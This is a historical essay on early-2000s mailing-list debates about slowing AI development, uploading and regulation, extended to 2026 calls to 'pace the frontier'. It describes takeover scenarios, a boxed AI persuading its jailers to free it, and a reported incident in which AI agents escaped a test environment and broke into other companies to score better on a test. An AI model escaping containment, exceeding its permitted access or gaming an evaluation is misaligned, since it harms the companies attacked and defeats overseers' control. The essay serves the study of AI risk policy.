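Yudkowsky replied that nobody could avoid every risk of extinction and that people should choose the smallest. He compared accepting a 20 percent risk with a plan that has a 1 percent chance of removing all risk and a 99 percent chance of leaving a 60 percent risk. The total risk under the second plan is 59.4 percent, almost three times as high. With the same risks, the second plan is better if its chance of success exceeds two thirds. The comparison therefore depends on how likely a slowdown is to work, and the 1 percent was only an illustration. It also describes Leitl's view poorly,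 since he had already said that he hoped only to reduce the risk. But Yudkowsky reasonably asked for a detailed account of why slowing down would make people safer.

The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked what it would mean to be "ready" and how anyone would know. On 1 May Leitl answered that he meant making people less vulnerable, and explained how he thought AI might kill them.

Leitl began by arguing that computers were improving much faster than people were learning to program them, so programs used a shrinking share of what the machines could do. He expected this gap to widen with molecular circuits and chips that software could rewire. Fast optical networks would connect these machines worldwide. Together they might amount to "a brain the size of a planet", running bloated and faulty programs.

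Then somebody would find an evolutionary method that used this hardware far better than human programmers could, and would use the method to breed the core of an AI. The AI would get onto the network, by accident or because its maker released it, and could grow very quickly there because the computers it needed would already exist. People would soon lose control, and soon afterwards they might die "as a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". Leitl compared the AIs to the first living things, which probably consumed the chemical systems that came before them.

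Later writers call this kind of unused capacity a "hardware overhang". It is a reason to expect a hard takeoff even if the AI does not invent better computers first.

### Sandberg asks why the jump should be sudden

Sandberg agreed that hardware was improving faster than software, but he noticed that Leitl had tacitly assumed software would improve in one sudden jump. Programmers wasted computing power because faster machines cost less than better programs. If progress in chips slowed for a while, he argued, companies would have a strong reason to use their machines more efficiently, and they would take up much of the unused capacity before an AI could exploit it.

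Leitl admitted the assumption, which he had extrapolated from four or five decades in which the gap had grown. He thought computer scientists were too attached to their usual methods to close it. Evolutionary programs running on rewirable chips had already produced very compact circuits that engineers found hard to understand. He expected the jump to come when the mutation rule, which determines how each program differs from its parent, began to evolve too. Every improvement in that rule would make the next one easier to find. The programs would then gain computing power by taking over computers across the network.

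He also described how the danger might pass. If an unorthodox method gave good results early, everyone would rush to adopt it, and there would be no explosion. An early and fairly stupid network worm might also help, because although it would bring down the internet and much of the economy, people would then have to repair the security holes that a later AI would need.

Sandberg had tried to evolve mutation rules himself and found it very hard. He replied that a rule that suits one problem usually fails on another, and that evolutionary methods work well on small, specialized parts but badly on large, vaguely defined problems. He had seen no evidence that a large amount of computing power alone would produce intelligence. How much of the network an AI could capture would depend, he said, on the security habits of the time, which nobody could predict.

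Leitl conceded much of Sandberg's argument, joking that Sandberg was no fun to argue with because he spotted half-baked arguments at once. He agreed that computers could generate random programs forever without result if the starting conditions were wrong, and that getting past the barrier "might take several decades of hard work". He still thought researchers had not given evolution a fair trial, because they used tiny populations, few generations and a fixed mutation rule.

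Sandberg had the stronger argument, because Leitl could not point to any experiment in which a mutation rule had started to improve itself without limit. But a jump is still possible despite this concession. If the crucial idea takes decades to find and computers keep improving in the meantime, more unused computing capacity will be available when somebody finds it.

Damien Sullivan, another member, doubted that an evolved AI would lead to a Singularity. He thought its code would be a "cryptic mess", easier to modify than a human brain but still hard for the AI to improve. Leitl replied that a whole population of such programs would be working on their own code and hardware. He expected them to be excellent at physics, since it is largely symbol manipulation, which humans did not evolve to do well. Programs that capable would be dangerous even if they never understood their own design, but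 Leitl assumed that evolution could produce them.

### Why uploads would be late, and what they were for

Leitl also acknowledged that uploading would be difficult. In the same message of 1 May, he wrote that the brain has no clean design that an engineer could summarize, so the first uploads would have to imitate it neuron by neuron. They would be slow and use a lot of power. An evolved AI would fit its hardware closely, while an upload would run through many layers of imitation, so the AI would be many orders of magnitude faster on the same computer. People might eventually find a more efficient way to represent a mind, but nobody knew how, and he expected the work to take a long time. Sandberg was more hopeful. He wrote a few days later that the brain was a mess but not a "hopeless" one, and that within years researchers might understand it well enough to start improving it.

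Leitl thought that uploads, once efficient, would keep changing until nobody could tell them from AIs. Humanity would then be safe from extinction because people would have become like the AIs that had threatened them. Those who refused to be uploaded would probably die when the faster minds rebuilt the world around them. He wondered whether to upload such people against their will and give each copy a day or two to decide whether to go on living.

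Leitl's proposal offered a strange kind of safety, because he expected a long wait followed by a transformation that would leave hardly a trace of human biology. More had also recommended merging with machines, but he imagined people absorbing each advance as it came. Anyone who doubted, as Joy did, that an upload would still be human would see Leitl's plan as another way to lose humanity.

Leitl himself saw a more practical problem, which was that the first people to convert "might grow impatient" and refuse to wait, leaving everyone else "dead meat, too". List members had worried about this before. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted in March 1999, observed that someone had to upload first and that nobody could be trusted, and suggested that a group do it together. In September 1999, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted, Leitl had called it "foolish at best" to rely on the first mind to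 transcend humanity holding back for everybody else, but his own plan now relied on the same restraint.

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article for *Extropy*, had already given a reason to doubt that restraint. Uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so Hanson expected evolution to favor those who reproduced most, and wages to fall as their numbers grew. He thought total wealth would rise, and he opposed delaying uploads. But if he was right about copying, uploads would enter the same Darwinian competition that made Leitl afraid of AI. They would at least start with human memories and attachments, which an evolved AI would lack.

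### June 2002: a ban while uploading catches up

In June 2002 Leitl went beyond asking for patience and called for fewer experiments with self-improving AI, starting with the most dangerous, and for promoting technologies that made people less vulnerable. AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal seemed safe to him, and he wanted to discourage only projects aiming at general human-level ability. The next day he referred to "a critical AI research ban", where "critical" meant able to set off runaway self-improvement. He now expected any AI that reached this point to destroy life on Earth by default, whether or not it had evolved.

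Leitl also objected to anyone making the decision for everyone else. He did not trust Yudkowsky or any other human to build such a machine, and he thought it inherently evil for an all-powerful AI to absolutely enforce any set of morals. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would have to learn how people reason about morality without giving its programmers a privileged position. Leitl replied that making the machine was already a huge and irreversible choice, which was true whatever the machine's morals turned out to be.

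Yudkowsky asked how uploading could come first. He recalled a scenario Leitl had sketched in conversation, in which five uploads would refuse to make themselves more intelligent, upload millions or billions of other people, and scatter them across the solar system before allowing the Singularity to begin. Yudkowsky called this far too hard to be feasible. Leitl dismissed it as an improvised and "idiotic" example and objected to the claim that the uploading would be forcible. Yudkowsky then asked how long the period of vulnerability would last and what would end it.

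Leitl answered that people were vulnerable because biological brains are slow, and that moving to faster hardware would fix this. He expected "no sharp closure"; people would block the dangerous paths until they felt safe, and at some point could face a runaway AI "as meaningful players". This was his closest answer to Broderick's question about readiness. It describes a goal, but a government could not use it to decide when to lift a ban.

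The most damaging objection came from Yudkowsky, who asked how the world could have computers able to upload millions of people while nobody had used the spare power "lying around in the basement" to create an AI. Leitl could hardly dispute the premise, because he had said himself that an upload would need far more computing power than an AI. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, the hardware for uploads would arrive about fifteen years after the hardware for AI if an upload needed a thousand times as much power, or thirty years after if it needed a million times as much.

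Leitl replied that people would advance the alternatives "while preventing a successful construction of a seed AI, obviously". Yudkowsky asked how they would do this, and added that a slowdown would restrain careful researchers more than military or rogue ones.

Leitl's plan would also have increased the unused computing capacity he was afraid of. Uploading requires much faster computers, so he would have had to let hardware improve while he held AI software back. A group that broke the ban in its last year would then have had far more computing power than one that broke it in the first. He could have avoided this by limiting hardware too, but that would have delayed uploading further.

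Ames (2002) objected more simply that millions of computers around the world could run such experiments and nobody could police them all. He equated relinquishment with suicide because bad actors would develop AI anyway. Leitl had answered this kind of argument the day before. He wrote that people who say "someone somewhere will do this" assume that the chance of success is 100 percent during the dangerous period and that nobody can intervene. His opponents had not shown that either assumption was true, though Leitl had not explained how to intervene.

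### Smigrodzki asks how many policemen

In *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) found Leitl's plan "much more congenial" than Yudkowsky's but doubted that anyone could stop AI research for long enough to develop uploading. He asked how many policemen and soldiers and what kind of laws it would take.

Leitl said he had no time for a proper analysis, but he listed some measures. Software makers would be liable for insecure products, and governments would break up the monopolies so that one flaw would not expose most of the world's computers to attack. Engineers would monitor network traffic in real time and build the network in sections that they could shut down separately. Somebody would track published research, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers. Dangerous work would take place under strict containment. He wrote that these measures guaranteed nothing but would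 reduce the risk with tolerable side effects.

Smigrodzki replied that most AI researchers meant to develop their systems on local machines, so network security would slow the spread of an AI but not its creation. He expected a desktop computer to match the brain by 2020, when even "garden-variety religious nuts" might assemble a superhuman mind from downloaded parts. To prevent that, governments would have to watch every computer and programmer in the world, which would require political union with China and Russia or a nuclear war against them. He did not think governments were frightened enough to try.

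Leitl considered the desktop forecast bogus. He expected brain-scale hardware no earlier than 2040, though he admitted that he had more or less made the date up, and he thought the software would take longer. He argued that evolving an AI would require facilities too large to hide, with perhaps a billion processors instead of a few hundred. He compared them to laboratories that genetically engineer dangerous germs, which also need trained experts, large budgets and special supplies, and which governments already regulated. Inspectors could also notice if several leading researchers suddenly disappeared from public view.

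The comparison makes the ban more plausible than Ames allowed, but only while AI needs large facilities. Smigrodzki also thought that an autocratic state could hide a project. He asked why Leitl was so outraged by current AI projects if they were as incompetent as he believed. Leitl answered that no existing project was a threat, but that the ideas might inspire more capable people and needed "counterpressure". Leitl's position is consistent, and he had a good reason for starting early because, as he had written in 2000, the longer people waited, the harder it would be to change course.

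### If AI arrives gradually

Gradual progress would remove most of the danger from unused hardware. Each better method would use some of the spare capacity and leave less for the next one, much as Sandberg suggested. Gradual progress would also give people time to react. Hal Finney had argued in October 2000 that progress to human-level AI would be slow and that companies would sell each improvement as it came. The public would therefore be discussing intelligent machines long before a superhuman one existed, and Finney thought it might then support "Turing Police", officers who hunt down illegal AIs. Atkins laughed at the idea of a well-informed public, but Leitl expected people to take notice once the field produced results.

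A slow rise makes it harder to decide when to stop, though. Leitl wanted to leave AI alone until it approached the dangerous level, but by then many businesses might depend on it. Each year of a gradual takeoff would make a ban easier to justify but also more expensive to impose. In his reply to Finney, Atkins had said he thought it extremely unlikely that a government would outlaw this kind of software after it had become a huge market.

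Later developments favor Leitl on several points. The most capable systems have come from companies with very large data centers, which are much easier to find than Smigrodzki's hobbyists. Leitl expected AI to be evolved, whereas these companies train it on data, but he was right that nobody would write such a system by hand and that people would struggle to understand the result. Yudkowsky now argues that today's language models are "black boxes" and that building a superintelligence by the same methods would kill everyone, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on his debate with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More.

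Uploading is still the weakest part of Leitl's plan. AI has advanced much faster than uploading, as both he and Yudkowsky expected, and a takeoff lasting several years would not give people time to upload if the neuroscience needs several decades. The case for delay is stronger if it doesn't depend on uploading. People could use the extra time to secure networks and study how AI systems behave, which would make them less vulnerable even if nobody were ever uploaded.

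The idea that people might be safer if they enhanced their own brains or merged with AI came up again in the 2026 debate, and Yudkowsky was skeptical. He had nevertheless come to support a harsher ban than the one Leitl had described. Mindplex reports that he wants a worldwide treaty against superintelligence, with the United States and China prepared to bomb data centers in countries that break it.

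## Whether a ban or a slowdown could work

In June 2002 Leitl said that enforcing his proposed ban on self-improving AI was a separate question, which people could settle later. Yudkowsky replied that enforcement was "the crux of the entire issue". He believed that no ban would hold and that a failed attempt would leave the world in more danger than no attempt. His argument against attempting a ban depended on both claims, because a ban might fail without doing any harm.

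### Vinge on competition

The argument that no ban would hold predates the dispute with Leitl. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the NASA symposium paper from which the debate took the term "Singularity", Vinge (1993) argued that if a Singularity can happen, it will. He wrote that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

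Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never come, but only for technical reasons. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants guessed that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and chips might stop improving before any machine "woke up".

Vinge applied the same reasoning to milder forms of control. Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines, or binding them with rules, and using only their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the jailers, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that led to release. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than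 an unrestricted one, so competitors would build the dangerous version.

Vinge's argument is convincing for ordinary automation, since a factory that refuses robots may well lose to one that buys them. It is less convincing for a machine that its makers cannot control. A superintelligence that kills everyone gives no advantage to the country that built it, so a government in deadly fear of such a machine would have no reason to build one and would want to stop its rivals from doing so. Competition defeats a ban mainly when some competitors doubt the danger or think they can manage it. Vinge also did not address timing. A law that stops the leading developer may still delay the machine by up to five years if the next developer is five years behind.

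Vinge thought people could still affect the outcome. He wrote that they had the freedom to choose the initial conditions, and that small things set off avalanches. He wanted more attention to "intelligence amplification", meaning ways to make a person and a computer more capable together, such as human-computer teams in chess tournaments. But he did not want to cut AI research to pay for it.

### Who slows down first

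Yudkowsky added in his reply to Leitl that an attempt to slow AI would slow non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. He had already warned in *Creating Friendly AI* that if society outlawed AI research, or merely considered it irresponsible, the most advanced project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety.

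The order is plausible if the restraint relies on conscience and reputation. A campaign that persuades researchers to quit will mostly persuade the conscientious ones, and a military laboratory can ignore public disapproval more easily than a university can. But a treaty between governments could start with the military projects that Yudkowsky put near the end, and a limit on the sale of powerful computers would affect careless buyers as much as careful ones.

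He also assumed that the projects left running could make progress without the others. If a rogue state mostly copies what open laboratories publish, slowing the laboratories slows the rogue state too. The first dangerous AI would then arrive later, although the laboratories would have a smaller lead when it did.

Yudkowsky had good reason to worry about a careful project losing some of its lead. In *Creating Friendly AI* he considered a "controlled ascent", in which a young AI slows its own self-improvement so that its programmers can keep up. He wanted this to take little time compared with the project's lead over its rivals, since a careless competitor might otherwise overtake it. He wanted the careful project to save its lead for slowing down at the very end, and thought a general slowdown would use it up beforehand.

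Yudkowsky told Leitl that he expected either a successful Singularity or the extinction of humanity. On that view, delay could only prolong the period in which something might go wrong. Anyone who thinks people could live safely for a century or two with good computers and no superintelligence will value delay much more highly.

### The arithmetic

In April 2001 Yudkowsky compared going ahead, with a 20 percent risk of extinction, to a slowdown. The slowdown had a 1 percent chance of removing all risk, but if it failed the risk would be 60 percent, which made its total risk 59.4 percent. The 60 percent figure reflected what might follow a failed ban, such as "rogue factions" building AI or nanotechnology in secret. He thought that Joy would choose the slowdown anyway, because someone who cannot tolerate any risk of extinction sees 20 percent and 60 percent as the same disaster.

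To see how much depends on his choice of numbers, let *p* be the chance that a slowdown works, *f* the risk if it fails, and *g* the risk of going ahead. If success removes all risk, the total risk of the slowdown is (1 − *p*) × *f*. This is lower than *g* whenever

*p* > 1 − *g*/*f*.

With Yudkowsky's figures, *p*, the slowdown's chance of success, must exceed 1 − 20/60, or two thirds. If a failed slowdown raises the risk only to 25 percent, *p* must exceed 1 − 20/25, or 20 percent. If failure leaves the world no worse off than going ahead would have, any chance of success is enough.

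A successful slowdown might reduce the risk without eliminating it, which is all Leitl had hoped for. If the remaining risk is *s*, the condition becomes *p* > (*f* − *g*)/(*f* − *s*). The table shows how likely a slowdown must be to succeed when going ahead carries a 20 percent risk.

| Risk after a failed slowdown | Needed if success removes all risk | Needed if success leaves a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
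| 25% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 88% |

The last row contains the figure from *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky repeated the comparison with a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk and "an alleged 5% chance" of avoiding risk entirely. That plan's total risk is 85.5 percent. The two versions date from the same few months, and he gave no evidence for either the 60 or the 90 percent figure. He assumed every input to illustrate a mistake in reasoning.

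The 20 percent figure matters as much. Someone who puts the risk of going ahead at 50 percent, and keeps Yudkowsky's 60 percent for failure, needs only a one in six chance of success to favor a slowdown. The comparison also assumes that a slowdown either works or fails. A treaty that holds for three years and then collapses fits neither case, and whether it helped depends on what people did in that time.

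So the arithmetic supports Yudkowsky only if a failed slowdown makes matters much worse. The argument about who slows first is one reason to expect that, and he had another reason, about computers.

### Why he thought delay would make AI more dangerous

In March 2001, Yudkowsky estimated that a single chip performed about a billion operations a second and that this doubled every couple of years. The computing power of the whole internet grew faster, probably doubling in less than nine months. In his view, the intelligence a person needs to create AI starts far above human ability and slowly falls as computers improve. Someone creates AI when it falls to the level of the best existing project.

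Yudkowsky argued that faster computers would make AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly, because Friendliness depends on design and understanding. At first, only brilliant people could build an AI, and he hoped they would be brilliant enough to make it safe. Later, a good hacker could build one, and with a global network a million times as powerful as a brain, somebody might even create AI by accident. He concluded that it would be best to build Friendly AI shortly after computers first made it possible. He added that with enough computing power, a careless project might gain a real advantage in speed, and that humanity might be all right with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

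This argument holds only if computers keep improving during the slowdown and safety is a fairly small part of the work. Yudkowsky considered a halt to chip progress but dismissed it as politically absurd. He expected even a hurried project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. If he was right, a few more years would add little because the safety work would have been finished anyway, but those years could decide the outcome if safety turns out to be the harder part. He based his estimate on his own theory of how to build a Friendly AI, which nobody had tested on a working AI.

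### Relinquishment and regulation as policies

Yudkowsky ended *Creating Friendly AI* by grading three policies. He gave relinquishment and regulation a minus sign and "selective support" a plus.

His objection to relinquishment began with Joy's use of the word "we". Humanity does not decide things together, he wrote, and if it could agree not to develop AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. He distinguished technologies such as cloning, which a ban can control by keeping them rare, from "catalytic" ones such as AI, where a ban fails the first time anybody succeeds in developing the technology. As a test, he suggested that the world first give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. This test is harsher than necessary, because making a country surrender a weapon it relies on is harder than stopping it from building one it has never had.

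He expected a partial ban to do harm. Academics would stop spreading the theory of Friendly AI, and the remaining projects would disappear from public view. Even a campaign that changed no laws would give all AI researchers a bad name, including the careful ones. He thought the campaign's supporters would be unlikely to notice this harm because they would not plan for failure.

Rather than regulation, Yudkowsky relied on what he thought was an existing tendency for the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle the problem of Friendliness. He thought a review board would help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and it would impose its ideas on all the others too. He expected Congress to demand unbreakable commands like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought would not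 work on a mind that could rewrite itself.

He also doubted that any court could check compliance. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into cleanly separated parts. Programmers who understand modular code would try to write it without a law, while the rest would produce code that only looks modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole.

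Selective support meant helping the technology one wanted to arrive first, as the Singularity Institute was doing. Every supporter adds something to such an effort, whereas a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power behind it. But selective support does nothing about a reckless project that is already ahead. It also gave the institute, which wanted to build AI, a convenient reason to carry on, though a person with nothing to gain could still have found the reasoning sound.

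### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard thought that trusting bright researchers was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the organizations paying for the largest AIs would choose those AIs' goals, whatever the researchers wanted. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on wealthy organizations' five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Those organizations could hire the people with the crucial ideas or buy the ideas. Governments might seize the work and forbid its publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

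He therefore wanted a public movement to demand regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He compared the rules to those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

Later that month Hibbard told the SL4 list that governments could prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it. He considered prohibition technically impossible because outlaws could build AI unless technological progress stopped everywhere. He also thought it was politically unlikely because AI would create wealth and free people from work. He thought the public would reject unregulated AI just as it would reject unregulated nuclear power. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 1. Like Yudkowsky's percentages, this estimate was a judgment not based on data.

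Unlike most people in the debate, Hibbard also said what the rules should be. When the institute asked him for a draft of an enforceable regulation, he wrote one. The regulation he advocated governed an AI's "reinforcement values", the things a learning machine treats as reward. The reward would be human happiness, which the machine would recognize from faces, voices and body language. Designers would have to convince regulators that their designs were safe. Once safe AIs existed, he would trust them to design more intelligent ones and to check each other's work, so human inspectors would not have to understand every later generation.

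Hibbard's proposed rule is specific enough to enforce, but it is probably a bad one. A machine rewarded for smiles and cheerful voices may produce them in ways nobody would want, such as by drugging people. Yudkowsky had predicted that lawmakers would settle on a simple, plausible and wrong theory of safety, and Hibbard's proposal shows how easily a well-informed person could supply one.

Hibbard was more persuasive on whether regulation favors outlaws. He argued that secret projects would have to hide their large computers, skilled staff and use of networks, which would slow them down. Large corporations and government agencies, he thought, would cooperate if enforcement was aggressive. He could imagine the United States starting its own safe AI project, as large as the Manhattan Project or far larger, and pointed to a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion. If secrecy slows projects more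 than inspection does, the careless ones fall behind, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected. The argument depends on AI needing large facilities, as Hibbard believed it would.

Hibbard had less of an answer for countries that refuse to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would keep replacing dictatorships and learning to cooperate before the Singularity.

### Regulation and a hard takeoff

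Ben Goertzel thought that much of this quarrel was about how fast AI would take off. In a message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel wrote that government regulation and careful peer review might matter in a soft takeoff, but that a hard takeoff offers no such safeguards. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff and did not find that very reassuring.

Hibbard agreed that it would be too late for regulation if the Singularity came too quickly for the public to react, but he didn't expect that to happen. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because researchers had made no real progress on connecting a machine's words to sensory experience, such as the word "horse" to the sight and smell of horses. After that, he expected the Singularity to take years or decades more, since even a superintelligent mind would need a great deal of experience to acquire good judgment.

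His plan depended heavily on this forecast because he wanted regulation to begin only after some project achieved a breakthrough, which would be too late in a hard takeoff. He thought earlier regulation would just obstruct harmless experiments. A government could avoid having to react faster than the machine by requiring approval before anyone runs a dangerous experiment, but it would then have to act on a danger that nobody had yet seen.

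### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

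Vinge thought competitive pressure made restraint futile, whereas the signatories thought it made coordination necessary.

That same month Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A promise is then worthless without a penalty for breaking it. But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. If each would slow down once it was sure of the other, the companies mainly need a way to check on one another, which is much easier to arrange than penalties.

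In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could verify its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. The third was to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

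One of Amodei's reasons was an accident at OpenAI, which had revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, much as Leitl had wanted. The accident is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's old assumption that the most advanced projects would be best able to handle the danger. The pause also showed that a leading company could stop training for a while without waiting for its rivals.

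Amodei wrote that people had floated the idea of slowing AI "as far back as 2023", and that it made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The idea was older than that. Joy had called in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous research, and by April 2001 Leitl was asking people to "hold the horses". Yudkowsky raised much the same objection as Amodei when he asked Leitl what would end the period of danger. By 2026 Amodei thought researchers could use the time well, because they could now study models that were able to deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He believed that even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to slowing down too early is a fair criticism of a ban in 2002, when there was no such system to study. But people who wait for such systems may also wait too long, and Amodei himself feared that within six to twelve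 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Yudkowsky's prediction about who would slow first looks half right. Inside the United States, the heads of the leading commercial laboratories called for restraint together, so the careful minority did not have to hold back alone. Their investors pushed against restraint. Martin noted that AI stocks fell that week and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Between countries, the old argument was as strong as ever. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected an outright pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wanted the United States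 to keep its export controls, which shows he thought governments could restrain other countries as well as their own companies.

Amodei's second essay outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The proposal resembles Hibbard's monitoring agency more than Joy's relinquishment. Hibbard wanted the law to specify what an AI should value, whereas Amodei wanted it to govern how companies test their models and how fast they proceed. A regulator can enforce a waiting period without having a correct theory of Friendliness, so Yudkowsky's comparison with modular code is much weaker here. A speed limit also takes effect before a takeoff, which answers part of Goertzel's objection.

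It is unclear whether the limits are strict enough. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this wait absurdly short. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once full self-improvement began, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei had asserted, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

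Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the work would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) therefore wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland wanted the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

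Yudkowsky's arithmetic helps explain why Lifland and Amodei disagree. Amodei believes careful development can make the risk very small, in which case a pause is worth trying only if it is almost certain to succeed. Lifland thinks the risk will remain large for years, so even a doubtful negotiation is worth attempting. His plan to resume is also a way to limit the damage if the negotiation fails. Yudkowsky treated the risk after a failed slowdown as fixed, but people designing a slowdown can try to lower it by deciding in advance what to do if others refuse to join.

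## The case for building AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought a slowdown would fail, and he also wanted AI to arrive sooner than it otherwise would. He expected a war fought with molecular nanotechnology to kill everyone, and he thought a superhuman AI was by far the most likely way to prevent it. Bostrom, who was much less specific about dates, reached a similar conclusion in 2002. Both men feared extinction, as Joy and Leitl did, but they wanted AI early because they thought it was the one dangerous technology that might protect people from the others.

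### Yudkowsky's estimates of March 1999

In a message to the Extropians list, which den Otter quoted in a reply on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of "making it" at no more than 30 percent, and probably less. Without some kind of superhuman intelligence "real soon", he wrote, "we're dead meat". His realistic date for a seed AI that surpasses humans was 2020, though his most optimistic date for Elisson, the AI he was planning, was 2006. His realistic date for a nanotechnological war was some time before 2015, and the earliest he gave was 2003.

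The war comes before AI on both the realistic and the earliest estimated dates. AI could come first only if it arrived early or the war started late, which explains his hurry. He added that he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years, except that a longer wait gave humanity more time to wipe itself out.

The 30 percent was probably his estimate of the chance of reaching a Singularity at all, because he was sure that humanity would create one if it survived. He treated what happened afterwards as a separate risk. Later that day, Yudkowsky called the way the "Powers", the list's term for superintelligent beings, would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Together, these estimates would give a 15 percent chance of a Singularity that went well for humanity. He thought this was still about ten times as likely as all the other happy endings combined, which leaves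 1 or 2 percent for the others. He did not show how he had arrived at any of these numbers.

Den Otter thought, contrary to Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence, or "Power," was more dangerous than nanotechnology. He described nanoweapons as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and compared a Power among humans to a god among monkeys. He wanted to escape to Mars and delay the Singularity by almost any means until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that the Mars plan had effectively no chance, and that if everyone insisted on being first, they would all sabotage one another. He preferred a Power to "ravenous goo" because the Power might be benevolent, while the goo would certainly eat him. He concluded that people should create an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

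But people had to choose between some chance of a nanotechnological war and some chance of a hostile AI, so if the war was unlikely, the odds that the AI would be hostile mattered a great deal. That July, when Yudkowsky said slowing the Singularity was close to suicidal, den Otter agreed that both courses were extremely risky. He still thought the Singularity could do far more damage, and compared causing one to using a nuclear weapon against a riot.

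The case for speed therefore depended on a forecast of war that some list members did not believe. Lyle Burkhead wrote that the people in this discussion were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. Yudkowsky answered that the Earth obviously had a 1 percent chance of destruction, and asked why the figure should not be 10, 70 or 95 percent. He was right that no "mysterious protective field" guards humanity from its own mistakes, but that only makes 70 percent possible, and he needed evidence that it was likely.

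Billy Brown told Yudkowsky that humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early AI. Brown expected superhuman minds to emerge gradually, so no single one would ever be invincible. He still wanted faster progress, because he did not fear the Singularity and because people would keep dying until it came.

### Which success helps more

AI could come first only if people could build it without nanotechnology. In a message from around January 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was planning, while uploading would have to wait until after nanoweapons. IBM hoped Blue Gene would reach about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2005. Yudkowsky later estimated that the brain performs a hundred times as many, so he was counting on an AI that would use its hardware much more efficiently than a brain does.

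Two years after his forecast, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky made a case for the same order that did not depend on dates. He argued that people should take on AI first because developing it safely would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than developing nanotechnology safely would reduce the risk from AI. He had argued elsewhere that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called this "logically beside the point".

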